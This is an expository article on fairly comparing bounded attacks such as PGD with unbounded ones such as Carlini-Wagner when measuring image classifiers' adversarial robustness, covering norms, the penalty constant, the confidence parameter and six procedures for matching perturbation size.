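# How to compare adversarial attacks fairly when some of them do not limit the size of the perturbation

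## Why can the scores of bounded and unbounded attacks not be compared directly?

An adversarial attack alters the input of a machine-learning model, usually by a small amount, so that the model makes a mistake. The best-known attacks target image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that a change too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify an image. Researchers have devised attacks ever since, partly out of concern for security and partly because attacks are the usual way to measure a model's robustness. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 different attacks.

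A bounded attack searches within a fixed limit on how far it may change the input. An unbounded attack has no such limit but tries to keep the change small, so the size of the change is part of its result. The natural score for a bounded attack is its success rate, and the natural score for an unbounded attack is the typical size of the change. Problems arise when a paper reports a success rate for both.

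### Classifiers, adversarial examples and norms

The notation here follows Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. A classifier takes an input x, e.g. an image written out as n pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one of m labels. The network first computes m raw scores Z(x), one for each label, which researchers call logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

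F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

We interpret F(x)ᵢ as the probability that x belongs to class i, and the classifier outputs the most probable label, C(x). Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so C(x) is also the label with the largest logit.

An adversarial example is an input x plus a small perturbation δ that makes the classifier mislabel it. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a specific wrong label t. How the attacker picks t affects how large δ must be. This section considers white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients through it.

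"Close" needs a measure, and four norms of δ are in common use:

- L0: the number of coordinates (or pixels) that change at all.
- L1: the sum of the absolute changes.
- L2: the Euclidean length, i.e. the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- L∞: the largest change to any single coordinate.

A perturbation's size can only be interpreted if the norm is stated, because the norm can change which of two perturbations is larger. On a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives a perturbation of size 0.1 in L∞, 2.8 in L2, 78.4 in L1 and 784 in L0. Switching a single pixel from black to white gives 1 in all four, so it is the larger perturbation in L∞ and the smaller one in the other three. As Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) point out in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, changing each of N coordinates by ε gives an L∞ size of ε but an L2 size of ε√N.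 On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, an L∞ limit of 8/255 therefore allows perturbations with an L2 size of up to about 1.74.

### Two optimisation problems

A bounded, or fixed-budget, attack starts from a budget ε, the largest perturbation size it may use, and tries to solve

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where y is the correct label and L is a loss that grows as the classifier's answer for y gets worse. The standard example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and pulls the result back inside the budget after each one.

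A minimum-norm attack turns the problem round:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

In the targeted version, the condition becomes C(x + δ) = t. The misclassification condition is hard to use with gradient methods because it is either met or not, so it gives them no gradient to follow. Szegedy and colleagues, and later Carlini and Wagner, therefore replaced it with a penalty. Their attacks minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation size and a misclassification loss, which discourages a large δ but does not rule it out. Dong and colleagues note that such a method is not guaranteed to end with a perturbation below any required distance.

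Cinà and colleagues treat the fixed-budget and minimum-norm problems as two ways to settle the same trade-off between how badly the classifier errs and how far the input has moved. A fixed-budget attack isn't penalized for using its whole budget, so PGD can keep raising the loss after the classifier errs, until its steps run out. A minimum-norm attack minimizes the size of the perturbation, so its best stopping point is just past the boundary between two labels.

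Bounded and unbounded attacks produce different kinds of examples. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attacked images can be detected from the classifier's highest probability alone. On a VGG16 network, the area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) was 0.96 for separating Carlini-Wagner examples from clean images, but 0.50 for PGD examples. The network misclassified the Carlini-Wagner examples by a narrow margin and the PGD examples with high confidence.

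### A rate at one budget, and a spread of sizes

Let d(x) be the size of the perturbation with which an attack fools the classifier on input x. Cinà and colleagues define the success rate at budget ε, the usual score for fixed-budget attacks, as the share of inputs with d(x) ≤ ε. For minimum-norm attacks, evaluators report the mean or median of d(x) instead. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) made the same division several years earlier. It scores attacks that aim at a given perturbation size by their probability of success as a function of ε, and attacks that always succeed by the expected size of their perturbations.

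A bounded attack's success rate depends heavily on its perturbation budget, ε. In *Evasion Attacks* (2026), an MNIST digit classifier kept 97.58% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.02, 75.14% at 0.10, 32.47% at 0.15 and 0.41% at 0.30. The model and attack were the same throughout, so an author could make the attack look harmless or devastating by choosing ε.

An unbounded attack sets no limit ε on the size of the perturbation δ, so the attacker can turn the image into a picture of something else. Its success rate should therefore be near 100% on any model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that on MNIST the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, and that an L∞ change of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniform grey. The paper concludes that an unbounded attack that falls short of 100% is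 being applied incorrectly. The success rate is thus a check on the attack's search and gives almost no information about the model.

An unbounded attack's success rate can still refute a claim about a defence. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then reached 100% on both distilled and ordinary networks, which refuted the idea that distillation had removed adversarial examples. Because the two rates are identical, one has to compare perturbation sizes to find out whether distilled networks need larger perturbations to fool them.

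A fixed-budget attack becomes unbounded if the budget is large enough. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran PGD on LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model that answers questions about images. Accuracy fell from 87.4% on clean images to 80.4% at an L∞ budget of 2/255, and to 51.4% at 255/255. The last budget covers the whole range of pixel values, so the attack could have produced any image. Some of the remaining 51.4% may come from questions that the model can answer without the image. The rest probably remains because 30 steps of PGD failed to find images that would have made the model answer wrongly, so it should not be counted as robustness.

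### Two definitions of robustness

Behind the two scores stand two definitions of what it means for a model to be robust, and Carlini and colleagues write out both. Let D(x, x′) be the distance between the original and the altered input. One definition is the expected worst-case loss within a budget:

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ]

The other is the expected minimum distance:

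E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ min D(x, x′) over all x′ in A₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ ]

Here f is the model, and A₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ is the set of inputs that count as adversarial for x. In the untargeted case, these are all the inputs that f labels incorrectly, and in the targeted case, they are all the inputs that f labels as t. Carlini and colleagues allow the median in place of the mean.

Both definitions describe the same distribution of minimal distances, where an input's minimal distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the average worst-case loss within ε is the share of inputs whose minimal distance is below ε. A fixed-budget score therefore gives the share of the distribution below one point, while a minimum-norm score gives its centre.

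The success rate at a given budget ε and the mean minimal distance do not determine each other. Suppose every input has a minimal distance of 1.0 on one model, while on another half the inputs have 0.1 and half have 1.9. Both models have a mean of 1.0. At ε = 0.5, a perfect attack succeeds on none of the inputs of the first model and half the inputs of the second. At ε = 1.5, it succeeds on all the inputs of the first and still only half the inputs of the second. In general, a mean of μ gives only the bound from Markov's inequality, that at most a fraction μ/ε of inputs can have a minimal distance of ε or more. For budgets below the mean, this fraction exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information.

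Real attacks also introduce error, because nobody can compute the minimal distance exactly for a network of realistic size, and an attack finds only an upper bound on it. A weak search therefore makes the model look more robust than it is, because the success rate of a bounded attack is too low or the mean perturbation size of an unbounded attack is too large. These two errors have different units, and there is no general way to convert one into the other.

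### What to report for an unbounded attack

Carlini and colleagues therefore say that evaluations of unbounded attacks should report distortion (their word for perturbation size), not the success rate. They prefer to summarize distortion by its mean or median, and to plot success rate against distortion. They also allow evaluators to choose a threshold and count every adversarial example beyond it as a failure, provided they state the threshold. The threshold acts as a perturbation budget, which makes the success rate of a Carlini-Wagner attack meaningful.

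*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) tests a classifier that assigns each input to the class of the nearest learned prototype, trained with and without a penalty for magnifying small differences between inputs. The paper follows the rule by plotting accuracy against the L∞ budget for PGD and giving the mean L2 size of the perturbations for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

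On MNIST the two scores agree. The penalised model kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.20, where all the models without the penalty had dropped to nearly zero, and the mean size of the Carlini-Wagner perturbations rose from 1.57 to 2.93 with the penalty. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the scores disagree. The penalised prototype model again did best under PGD, but the mean Carlini-Wagner size was 0.194 both with and without the penalty. These results are compatible because the two attacks use different norms, and a mean can stay the same while the share of inputs below a given size changes. A success rate for the Carlini-Wagner attack would presumably have been about 100% for every model, which would have hidden both the gain on MNIST and the lack of one on CIFAR-10.

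Such tables do exist. Capelli and colleagues attacked two classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, with four untargeted attacks, and state a budget of 8/255 for all of them. Besides PGD and Carlini-Wagner they used BIM, a close relative of PGD, and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary by treating the boundaries as flat and correcting itself step by step. They report these success rates:

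| Attack | Norm | Problem the attack was designed for | VGG16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | L∞ | fixed budget | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| PGD | L∞ | fixed budget | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| DeepFool | L2 | minimum norm | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Carlini-Wagner | L2 | minimum norm | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The success rates in the table cannot be used to rank the attacks, even though Carlini-Wagner has the highest. PGD missed 5% of the VGG16 inputs because it found nothing that worked within 8/255. The Carlini-Wagner attack as published has no size limit, so it could use as large a perturbation as each image required, and it might well have scored 1.00 again on a model twice as robust. Capelli and colleagues do not report perturbation sizes alongside the rates, and 8/255 in L∞ is not the same limit as 8/255 in L2 anyway. DeepFool has no size limit either, so its rate of 0.53 suggests that the search stopped early,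 but this cannot be confirmed without the sizes and settings. The study is about attack detectors and uses the table only to document its test material, not to rank attacks, but the same four rows would be misleading in a paper proposing a new attack.

An attack's name in a results table may not show whether the attack is bounded. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) follows two earlier implementations in which "C&W∞" is PGD run inside an ε-ball with the Carlini-Wagner loss in place of the usual one. That attack is bounded, so its success rate can be compared directly with PGD's at the same ε. A reader who sees only "C&W" has to check whether it refers to this version or the original unbounded attack.

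Researchers who notice the problem have dealt with it in different ways. Dong and colleagues left optimisation-based attacks out of their experiments as "not directly comparable", which avoids the error but leaves open which attack is stronger. *σ-zero* (2024), which presents a minimum-norm L0 attack, calls the comparison "not a straightforward task" and makes it by discarding every perturbation above the rival attacks' budget. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) mentions another common workaround, projecting the finished Carlini-Wagner perturbation back onto the L2 ball of radius ε. If the smallest perturbation that changes an image's classification has an L2 norm of 1.4, projection to a radius of 1.0 always fails, since by definition no perturbation of that size can work.

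## What determines the size of a Carlini-Wagner perturbation?

The size of a Carlini-Wagner perturbation depends on how far the input lies from the region where the classifier gives the target label, the settings for the penalty constant c and the confidence κ, and how well the search works. Researchers also use the name "CW" for procedures in which something else limits the size.

### The L2 attack step by step

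For an input x and a target label t, the L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

over all δ that keep x + δ a valid image. The first term is the squared size of the perturbation. The second is c times the misclassification loss

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The difference inside the outer maximum is the logit gap, the highest score among the other labels minus the score of t. It is positive when another label scores highest, zero on the boundary, and negative when t scores highest. The outer maximum keeps the loss from falling below −κ, so once t leads by κ, any further movement only adds to the distance term. Carlini and Wagner set κ = 0 when they measure perturbation sizes, so the best solution lies on the boundary. For untargeted attacks, *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony,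 Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) gives the same loss with the gap Z(x′)ᵧ − max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ y}, where y is the correct label.

Earlier attacks mostly used cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, instead of the logit gap, and this choice affects the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on MNIST. With random target labels, the mean L2 size was 3.47 for the logit gap and 4.35 for cross-entropy, although both succeeded on every image. Their explanation is that one value of c cannot suit a loss whose gradient changes by orders of magnitude on the way to the boundary. For instance, a loss built on the target's probability hardly changes near the original image and changes steeply near the boundary. With that loss, the attack needed an average c of about a million to start changing the image, and a c that large then far outweighs the distance term. The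 target's logit, however, rose almost linearly (correlation above 0.9) along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, so the same c works throughout.

To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner optimise over a new variable u and set

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(uᵢ) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every u gives a valid image and the optimiser needs no constraint. The substitution has little effect on the perturbation's size. With random targets, the mean size was 3.47 with tanh and 3.41 with pixels clipped after each step. Clipping inside the loss gave a larger mean, 4.11, because the gradient vanishes for any pixel that has overshot its limit, so gradient descent cannot bring it back.

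The attack uses Adam, a gradient method that adapts the step length for each coordinate. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum reached solutions of the same quality, but more slowly.

Carlini and Wagner choose c separately for each image, using binary search to look for the smallest value whose solution satisfies f ≤ 0. Each value they try requires running the whole optimisation again. They also propose starting from several random points around the image to avoid poor local minima.

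Finally, Carlini and Wagner round each pixel value to one of the 256 values that an image file can store. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, rounding can move the result by up to 0.11 in L2, while the mean size of their CIFAR-10 perturbations was only 0.17 for the easiest target label. Rounding can also undo a narrow misclassification, and they then restore it by changing one pixel value at a time.

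### The L∞ and L0 versions

The L∞ norm gives gradient descent very little to work with, because it depends only on the largest change. If two pixels have changed by almost the same amount, the optimiser reduces one, lets the other grow, and then swaps them. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the distance term by a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

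τ starts at 1. Whenever all the changes fit below it, the attack lowers τ by 10% and runs again, and it stops when they no longer fit. The last successful run gives the size. τ looks like a budget, but the attack finds it separately for each image and nobody sets it beforehand.

The L0 version calls the L2 attack repeatedly. After each call, it finds the pixel whose change lowers the loss least, restores its original value and freezes it. It stops when the L2 attack can no longer succeed by changing only the remaining pixels. The L0 size is the number of pixels that are not frozen. Because the procedure is greedy, Carlini and Wagner describe the final set as minimal but possibly not the smallest that exists. In both versions, they start c at a very low value and double it until the attack succeeds.

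### A linear example

The roles of c and κ are easiest to see when the logit gap falls linearly. Let the gap at x + δ be m − w·δ, where m > 0 is the gap at the original input and w is the gradient with which it closes, and ignore the limits on pixel values. The cheapest way to close the gap is to move along w. A perturbation of length s in that direction costs

s² + c · max(m − s‖w‖, −κ)

Until the loss reaches its floor, the derivative with respect to s is 2s − c‖w‖, so it pays to keep going up to s = c‖w‖/2. Beyond s = (m + κ)/‖w‖ the loss is at its floor and it never pays to continue. The solution therefore has size

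‖δ‖₂ = min( c‖w‖/2 , (m + κ)/‖w‖ )

With κ = 0, the second expression is m/‖w‖, the distance from x to the boundary, so a large enough c yields exactly the minimal distance. If c is too small, the perturbation does not reach the boundary. For example, if m = 4 and ‖w‖ = 2, the boundary is at a distance of 2. With c = 1, the perturbation has size 1, which is only half that distance, and the predicted class does not change. Every c from 2 upwards, even 1,000, gives the same perturbation of size 2.

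The confidence κ adds κ/‖w‖ to the size, provided c is large enough. The required c is 2(m + κ)/‖w‖². In the example, κ = 6 raises both the size and the required c from 2 to 5. *A Perturbation Resistant Transformation and Classification System for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) states that raising κ makes the misclassification more confident "at the expense of higher distortion". Attackers accept the extra size when they want an example to fool a second model too. A mean size measured with κ above zero is no longer an estimate of the minimal distance.

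A common way to search for c is to multiply it by ten until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halve the interval between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded. In this example, a search starting from 0.01 with nine trials would try 0.01, 0.1 and 1, which fail, then 10, 5.5, 3.25 and 2.125, which succeed, and finally 1.56 and 1.84, which fail. All four successes give a perturbation of size 2, so in the linear case the search only has to find a c above the threshold.

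The effect of a given c or κ depends on the scale of the network's logits. Multiplying all the logits in the example by 10 raises m to 40 and ‖w‖ to 20 without changing any input's label or moving the boundary. The required c drops from 2 to 0.2, and κ = 6 adds 0.3 to the size of the perturbation instead of 3. Dividing the original logits by 10 instead raises the required c to 20. An evaluator who had settled on c = 5 would then see the attack fail and might wrongly conclude that the model is more robust.

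Defensive distillation changes the scale of the logits in this way. Carlini and Wagner measured a mean L1 norm of 5.8 for the logits of an ordinary network and 482 for those of a network distilled at temperature 100, meaning that its logits were divided by 100 during training. When they searched for c separately for each image, the temperature had almost no correlation with the mean perturbation size on MNIST (−0.05), as the linear formula would suggest for a pure change of scale.

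Fooling distilled networks took somewhat larger perturbations than fooling ordinary ones. For random targets, the mean L2 size rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value, which is fair because 0.60 is still small, but the near-doubling on CIFAR-10 is a real difference.

Values of c from different papers may belong to different formulas. Szegedy and colleagues put their constant on the distance term, so in their attack a larger constant gives a smaller perturbation. Other papers write the Carlini-Wagner objective with the norm instead of the squared norm. In the linear example, the perturbation from that version is zero when c is below 1/‖w‖ and has norm (m + κ)/‖w‖ when c is above it.

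### How real networks differ

On a real network, too large a c can also make the perturbation larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner ran the L2 attack on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. Below 0.1 it rarely succeeded, which agrees with the formula. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations grew, whereas in the linear example their size stays constant. Carlini and Wagner attribute the growth to greedy first steps. With a large c, the optimiser first moves in whatever direction closes the gap fastest, regardless of distance, and this need not lead to the nearest part of a curved boundary. Once the perturbation has crossed the boundary, the distance term pulls it back towards x, but presumably to the part it has just crossed and not to a nearer part elsewhere.

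This is why the attack searches for the smallest c that works. That c is not always the best one, but the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the one from the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

No single value of c suits every image. Rony and colleagues recorded the best c that the search found for each MNIST image, and the values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, or about 0.0005 to 32. The distribution also varied between models, and networks that had undergone adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) often needed a higher c. The linear formula gives a plausible reason. If d = m/‖w‖ is the distance to the boundary, the c required at κ = 0 is 2d/‖w‖, and adversarial training tends to make d larger and the gradient smaller. A fixed c that works on an ordinary network can therefore be too small for a defended one, which makes the defence look more effective than it is.

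Rony and colleagues also measured what happens when the attack has less room to search. They attacked 1,000 MNIST images with the full attack and with two reduced versions limited to 100 steps in total, for which they had tuned the learning rate and the starting value of c. The table gives the success rate and the mean L2 size over the successful attacks:

| Search | Any wrong label | Hardest wrong label |
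|---|---|---|
| 9 values of c, up to 10,000 steps each | 100%, size 1.40 | 100%, size 2.54 |
| 4 values of c, 25 steps each | 100%, size 1.74 | 69.9%, size 5.01 |
| c fixed at 1, 100 steps | 99.4%, size 1.59 | 31.7%, size 2.61 |

For the easiest label, fixing c barely lowers the success rate and makes the perturbations about 14% larger. For the hardest label, the attack with a fixed c fails on two images in three. Stopping after 100 steps may explain part of this failure, but the fixed c probably explains much of it, because trying four values of c within the same 100 steps more than doubled the success rate. However, the four-value runs also used a larger learning rate. They produced larger perturbations too, since 25 steps for each value are too few to shrink a perturbation once it works.

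Even the full search sometimes ends well above the minimal distance. Rony and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained MNIST model with three methods: the full Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool, and their own attack DDN, which adjusts the radius of a sphere around the image instead of weighing two terms. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image, with a mean perturbation size of 2.08. When they kept the smallest perturbation any of the three found for each image, the mean was 1.69. The Carlini-Wagner mean was therefore at least 23% above the mean minimal distance. On the undefended MNIST model, the corresponding means were 1.396 and 1.378, a difference of just over 1%.

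### Three procedures under one name

The label "CW" in a results table can stand for the full attack with a search over c, for a single run with a fixed c, or for PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss. The formula for the linear example changes as follows:

| Procedure | Settings that identify it | Size in the linear example (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | κ, number of search steps, initial c | (m + κ)/‖w‖ |
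| Single run | one value of c, no search | min( c‖w‖/2 , (m + κ)/‖w‖ ) |
| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss | budget ε, step size α | min( ε , (m + κ)/‖w‖ ) |

The full attack comes close to a minimum-norm attack when κ = 0. It is easy to recognise from its settings. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used attack library, lists them as the confidence (κ), the learning rate, the number of binary search steps, the number of iterations per search step and the initial c. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* gives a similar list, with κ = 0, and reports the mean perturbation size. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* also gives a similar list, with nine search steps and an initial c of 0.001, but it reports accuracy within an L2 budget, which requires a further step such as clipping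 the finished perturbation.

A single run with a fixed c neither finds the smallest perturbation nor keeps it within a set bound. The term c‖w‖/2 limits the size, but it depends on the model's gradient, so the same c sets different limits for different models. *RDI* (2025), which proposes a measure of robustness, appears to use a single run with a fixed c. It lists c = 1 for MNIST, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for CIFAR-100, mentions no search, and calls c the "confidence parameter", which is the usual name for κ. On CIFAR-10 the attack ran for only 10 steps of 0.01. If it used Adam and the tanh variable, as the published attack does, no pixel could change by much more than 0.05, so the short run would also have limited the perturbation.

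*Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) goes further from the original. It attacks models that answer questions about images, and it prints its "C&W" attack as a single loop in which c rises from 0.1 to 5 over five levels of severity. Here c serves as a dial for the strength of the attack. The loss is the squared difference between the model's internal representations of the altered and the original image, so the loop contains no wrong label to reach and no test of success that could guide a search over c. (As printed, the loop minimises this difference, which would leave the image unchanged. A minus sign is presumably missing.)

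PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss keeps the logit gap but drops the distance term, the constant c and the search. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which made PGD the standard attack, calls this version "CW" in its tables and uses "CW+" for the same attack with κ = 50. Its adversarially trained MNIST model had an accuracy of 93.2% under ordinary PGD with 40 steps, 94.0% under CW and 93.9% under CW+, all at ε = 0.3.

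Raising κ from 0 to 50 would greatly enlarge the perturbations of the full attack, but here, with PGD, it changed the accuracy by a tenth of a point. When κ = 0, the loss goes flat as soon as the label changes, so PGD stops changing the image. PGD continues when κ = 50, but the perturbation still can't exceed ε, and most of the extra changes are to images that the classifier already gets wrong.

Papers on defences have kept the abbreviation "C&W", and their description of the attack can mislead. In *Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021) introduce "C&W attack" with the full penalised objective, including c and the distance term. A reader who stopped at that formula would conclude that the attack had no size limit. In the next sentence, however, they explain that they follow earlier implementations which "replace cross-entropy loss with" the Carlini-Wagner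 loss in PGD. The settings, given several pages later, are ε = 0.031, a step size of 0.003, 30 steps and κ = 50.

Their results show that the CW∞ attack was bounded. For a standard adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 52.9% under PGD with 20 steps, 51.9% with 100 steps and 50.9% in the column headed CW∞. An unbounded attack that works properly would have reduced accuracy to near zero.

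The CW∞ column is still informative because changing the loss can change the ranking of defences at practically the same budget. MART, a defence that gives extra weight to misclassified examples, had the highest accuracy of the four existing defences under PGD with 20 steps (53.9%) and the lowest under CW∞ (49.9%). These results are a valid comparison of the two losses, but they don't show how large a perturbation the original Carlini-Wagner attack would need.

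Recent papers differ in how clearly they label this version. *MemLoss* (2025) writes "PGD with CW loss" and states that ε and the step size are the same as in its PGD test. *DIGN* (2026) uses the label CW-PGD100, which identifies both the method and the number of steps, and reports 78.83% accuracy, compared with 79.99% for PGD with 20 steps. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) writes only "CW∞" and adds that it uses the same perturbation budget as PGD. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) names the "Carlini-Wagner (CW)" attack and abbreviates it to CW-20, but the same passage gives 20 steps, ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255 for both CW and PGD. The original attack uses neither an ε nor a step size measured in pixel values, so CW-20 is almost certainly PGD with a different loss.

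The subscript in CW∞ is not enough to show what determines the perturbation's size, because Carlini and Wagner published their own L∞ attack. That attack uses a threshold τ that decreases from run to run, and a description of it should mention τ or how fast it decreases.

If a paper gives no settings, the reported score offers some evidence of how the attack was run. A mean perturbation size suggests the full attack. An accuracy within a point or two of the accuracy under PGD suggests that both attacks had the same budget. An accuracy well above zero does not establish that there was a budget, because a single run with too small a c also leaves many images correctly classified. In the example with m = 4 and ‖w‖ = 2, a run at c = 1 and PGD with an L2 budget of 1 both fail, but rescaling the logits would change only the result of the run at c = 1.

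## How can average perturbation size be matched, and what does the match hide?

The full Carlini-Wagner attack produces a perturbation of a different size for each image, while PGD uses one budget, ε, for all of them. The quickest way to compare the two is to run the Carlini-Wagner attack and use its average perturbation size as PGD's ε. But the average hides how much the sizes vary between images, so two equally good attacks can score 20 or more percentage points apart.

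### Five images and two perfect attacks

Suppose the smallest adversarial perturbations for five images have sizes 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 3.0, with a mean of 1.0. A perfect unbounded attack finds all five, so it succeeds on every image with a mean size of 1.0. A perfect bounded attack succeeds whenever an adversarial example exists within its budget, so with ε = 1.0 it succeeds on four images and fails on the one that needs 3.0. A results table would show success rates of 100% and 80% "at the same average perturbation size", although neither attack could be improved.

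The hard image causes the gap, because the unbounded attack could perturb it by three times the bounded attack's budget. It also changes the result for the other images. Without it, the mean is 0.5, and a bounded attack with ε = 0.5 succeeds on only two of the remaining four. Including it doubles the budget, and the bounded attack then succeeds on all four.

The gap can be much larger. If one image has a minimal distance of 0.2 and the other four have 1.2, the mean is again 1.0, but the perfect bounded attack succeeds on only 20% of the images.

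Matching the mean can even make the worse of two attacks look better. For example, a poor unbounded attack might perturb five images by 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 6.0, twice as much as necessary. The mean is 2.0, and a perfect bounded attack with ε = 2.0 still fails on the last image, which needs 3.0. The poor attack therefore wins by 100% to 80%. An unbounded attack that always succeeds cannot lose this comparison, however large its perturbations are.

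The mean perturbation sizes of real attacks can differ by more than a factor of two. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced FAB, a minimum-norm attack, and compared it with older ones. On an MNIST model adversarially trained against L∞ attacks, the mean L2 size was 1.12 for FAB, 1.76 for Carlini-Wagner and 4.95 for DeepFool. An evaluator who set PGD's budget to these means would give it a budget more than four times as large in the comparison with DeepFool as in the comparison with FAB. DeepFool's success rate would stay the same, so the table would not show how much worse it is than FAB.

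Using the median instead of the mean makes the gap in the example larger. The median distance is 0.6, and at ε = 0.6 a perfect bounded attack scores 60%, while the unbounded attack scores 100%. However, one extreme image cannot change the median, so the result would be the same if the hardest image needed 30 instead of 3. The median also makes the gap predictable. On a large test set without ties, half the images have minimal distances up to the median, so a perfect bounded attack scores about 50% there on any model. A bounded attack that scores above 50% at the unbounded attack's median size is therefore the stronger attack at that budget.

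A simple fix is to hold both attacks to the same limit. At a threshold of 1.0, the perfect unbounded attack also has only four perturbations that count, so both attacks score 80%. At 0.6, both score 60%. The poor attack with the doubled sizes scores 40% at 1.0, half the perfect bounded attack's score.

### Six matching procedures

Evaluators can match sizes in at least six ways:

1. Mean budget: run the unbounded attack on all images, average the sizes, and run the bounded attack with that average as ε.
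2. Tuned penalty: choose ε first, run the penalty attack, compare its mean size with ε, and adjust c or κ until the two agree.
3. Rescaling: run both attacks, multiply each finished perturbation by ε/‖δ‖ so that every one has size ε, and classify the images again.
4. Projection: run the unbounded attack, keep the perturbations that lie within ε, move each of the others to the nearest point of the ε-ball, and classify the images again.
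5. Image-by-image budgets: run one attack, record its perturbation size on each image, and run the bounded attack with that size as the image's own ε.
6. Common threshold: run the unbounded attack and count a success only where the perturbation size is at most ε, then run the bounded attack with the same ε.

The table gives the scores of the two perfect attacks on the five images, with ε = 1.0 wherever there is a single budget. The scores hold for flat decision boundaries, where lengthening a successful perturbation never undoes the misclassification.

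| Procedure | What it keeps equal | Unbounded | Bounded | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean budget | one attack's mean and the other's limit | 100% | 80% | the unbounded attack |
| Tuned penalty | one attack's mean and the other's limit | 100% | 80% | the penalty attack |
| Rescaling | the size of every perturbation | 80% | 80% | attacks whose directions still work at size ε |
| Projection | the largest size allowed | 80% | 80% | the bounded attack, which searched inside the limit |
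| Image-by-image budgets | the size available on each image | 100% | 100% | the bounded attack, if the other one is wasteful |
| Common threshold | the largest size allowed | 80% | 80% | the bounded attack, if the other one overshoots |

The mean budget does not even make the two averages equal. If the bounded attack stops as soon as the label changes, its perturbations have sizes 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, plus 1.0 on the image where it fails. The mean is 0.6, not 1.0. (Averaging over the successes alone would give 0.5, which brings in problems of its own.)

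If only the average perturbation size is limited, an attacker can use smaller perturbations on easy images and larger ones on hard images. With an average of 0.4, or a total of 2.0 over the five images, an attacker can fool the classifier on the four easiest images and leave the fifth unchanged, for a success rate of 80%. With a limit of 0.4 on each image, the best possible rate is 40%.

Tuning the penalty gives the penalty attack the same freedom. In the linear case, the perturbation has size min(c‖w‖/2, (m + κ)/‖w‖), where m is the logit gap and w is its gradient. If ‖w‖ = 2 and κ = 0 on all five images, and they share one c, the size is the smaller of c and the minimal distance. The evaluator has to set c = 0.65 to bring the mean down to 0.5. The attack then succeeds on three images and stops at 0.65 on the other two, so it scores 60%, while the bounded attack with ε = 0.5 scores 40%.

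To bring the mean up to 1.5, the evaluator can choose a large c and set κ = 1, which adds 0.5 to every perturbation. The penalty attack still scores 100% and the bounded attack still scores 80%. The only change is that the penalty attack's examples are larger than they need to be.

Rescaling changes perturbations after the attack has finished, so a successful attack can stop working. On a real network, a longer step in the same direction can lead out of the region with the wrong label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, searched along a fixed direction for the smallest step that fooled two models at once. They used a linear search instead of a binary one because the steps that work can form several separate intervals. Stretching a perturbation can also push pixel values out of their valid range, and clipping them back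 makes the perturbation shorter than ε again.

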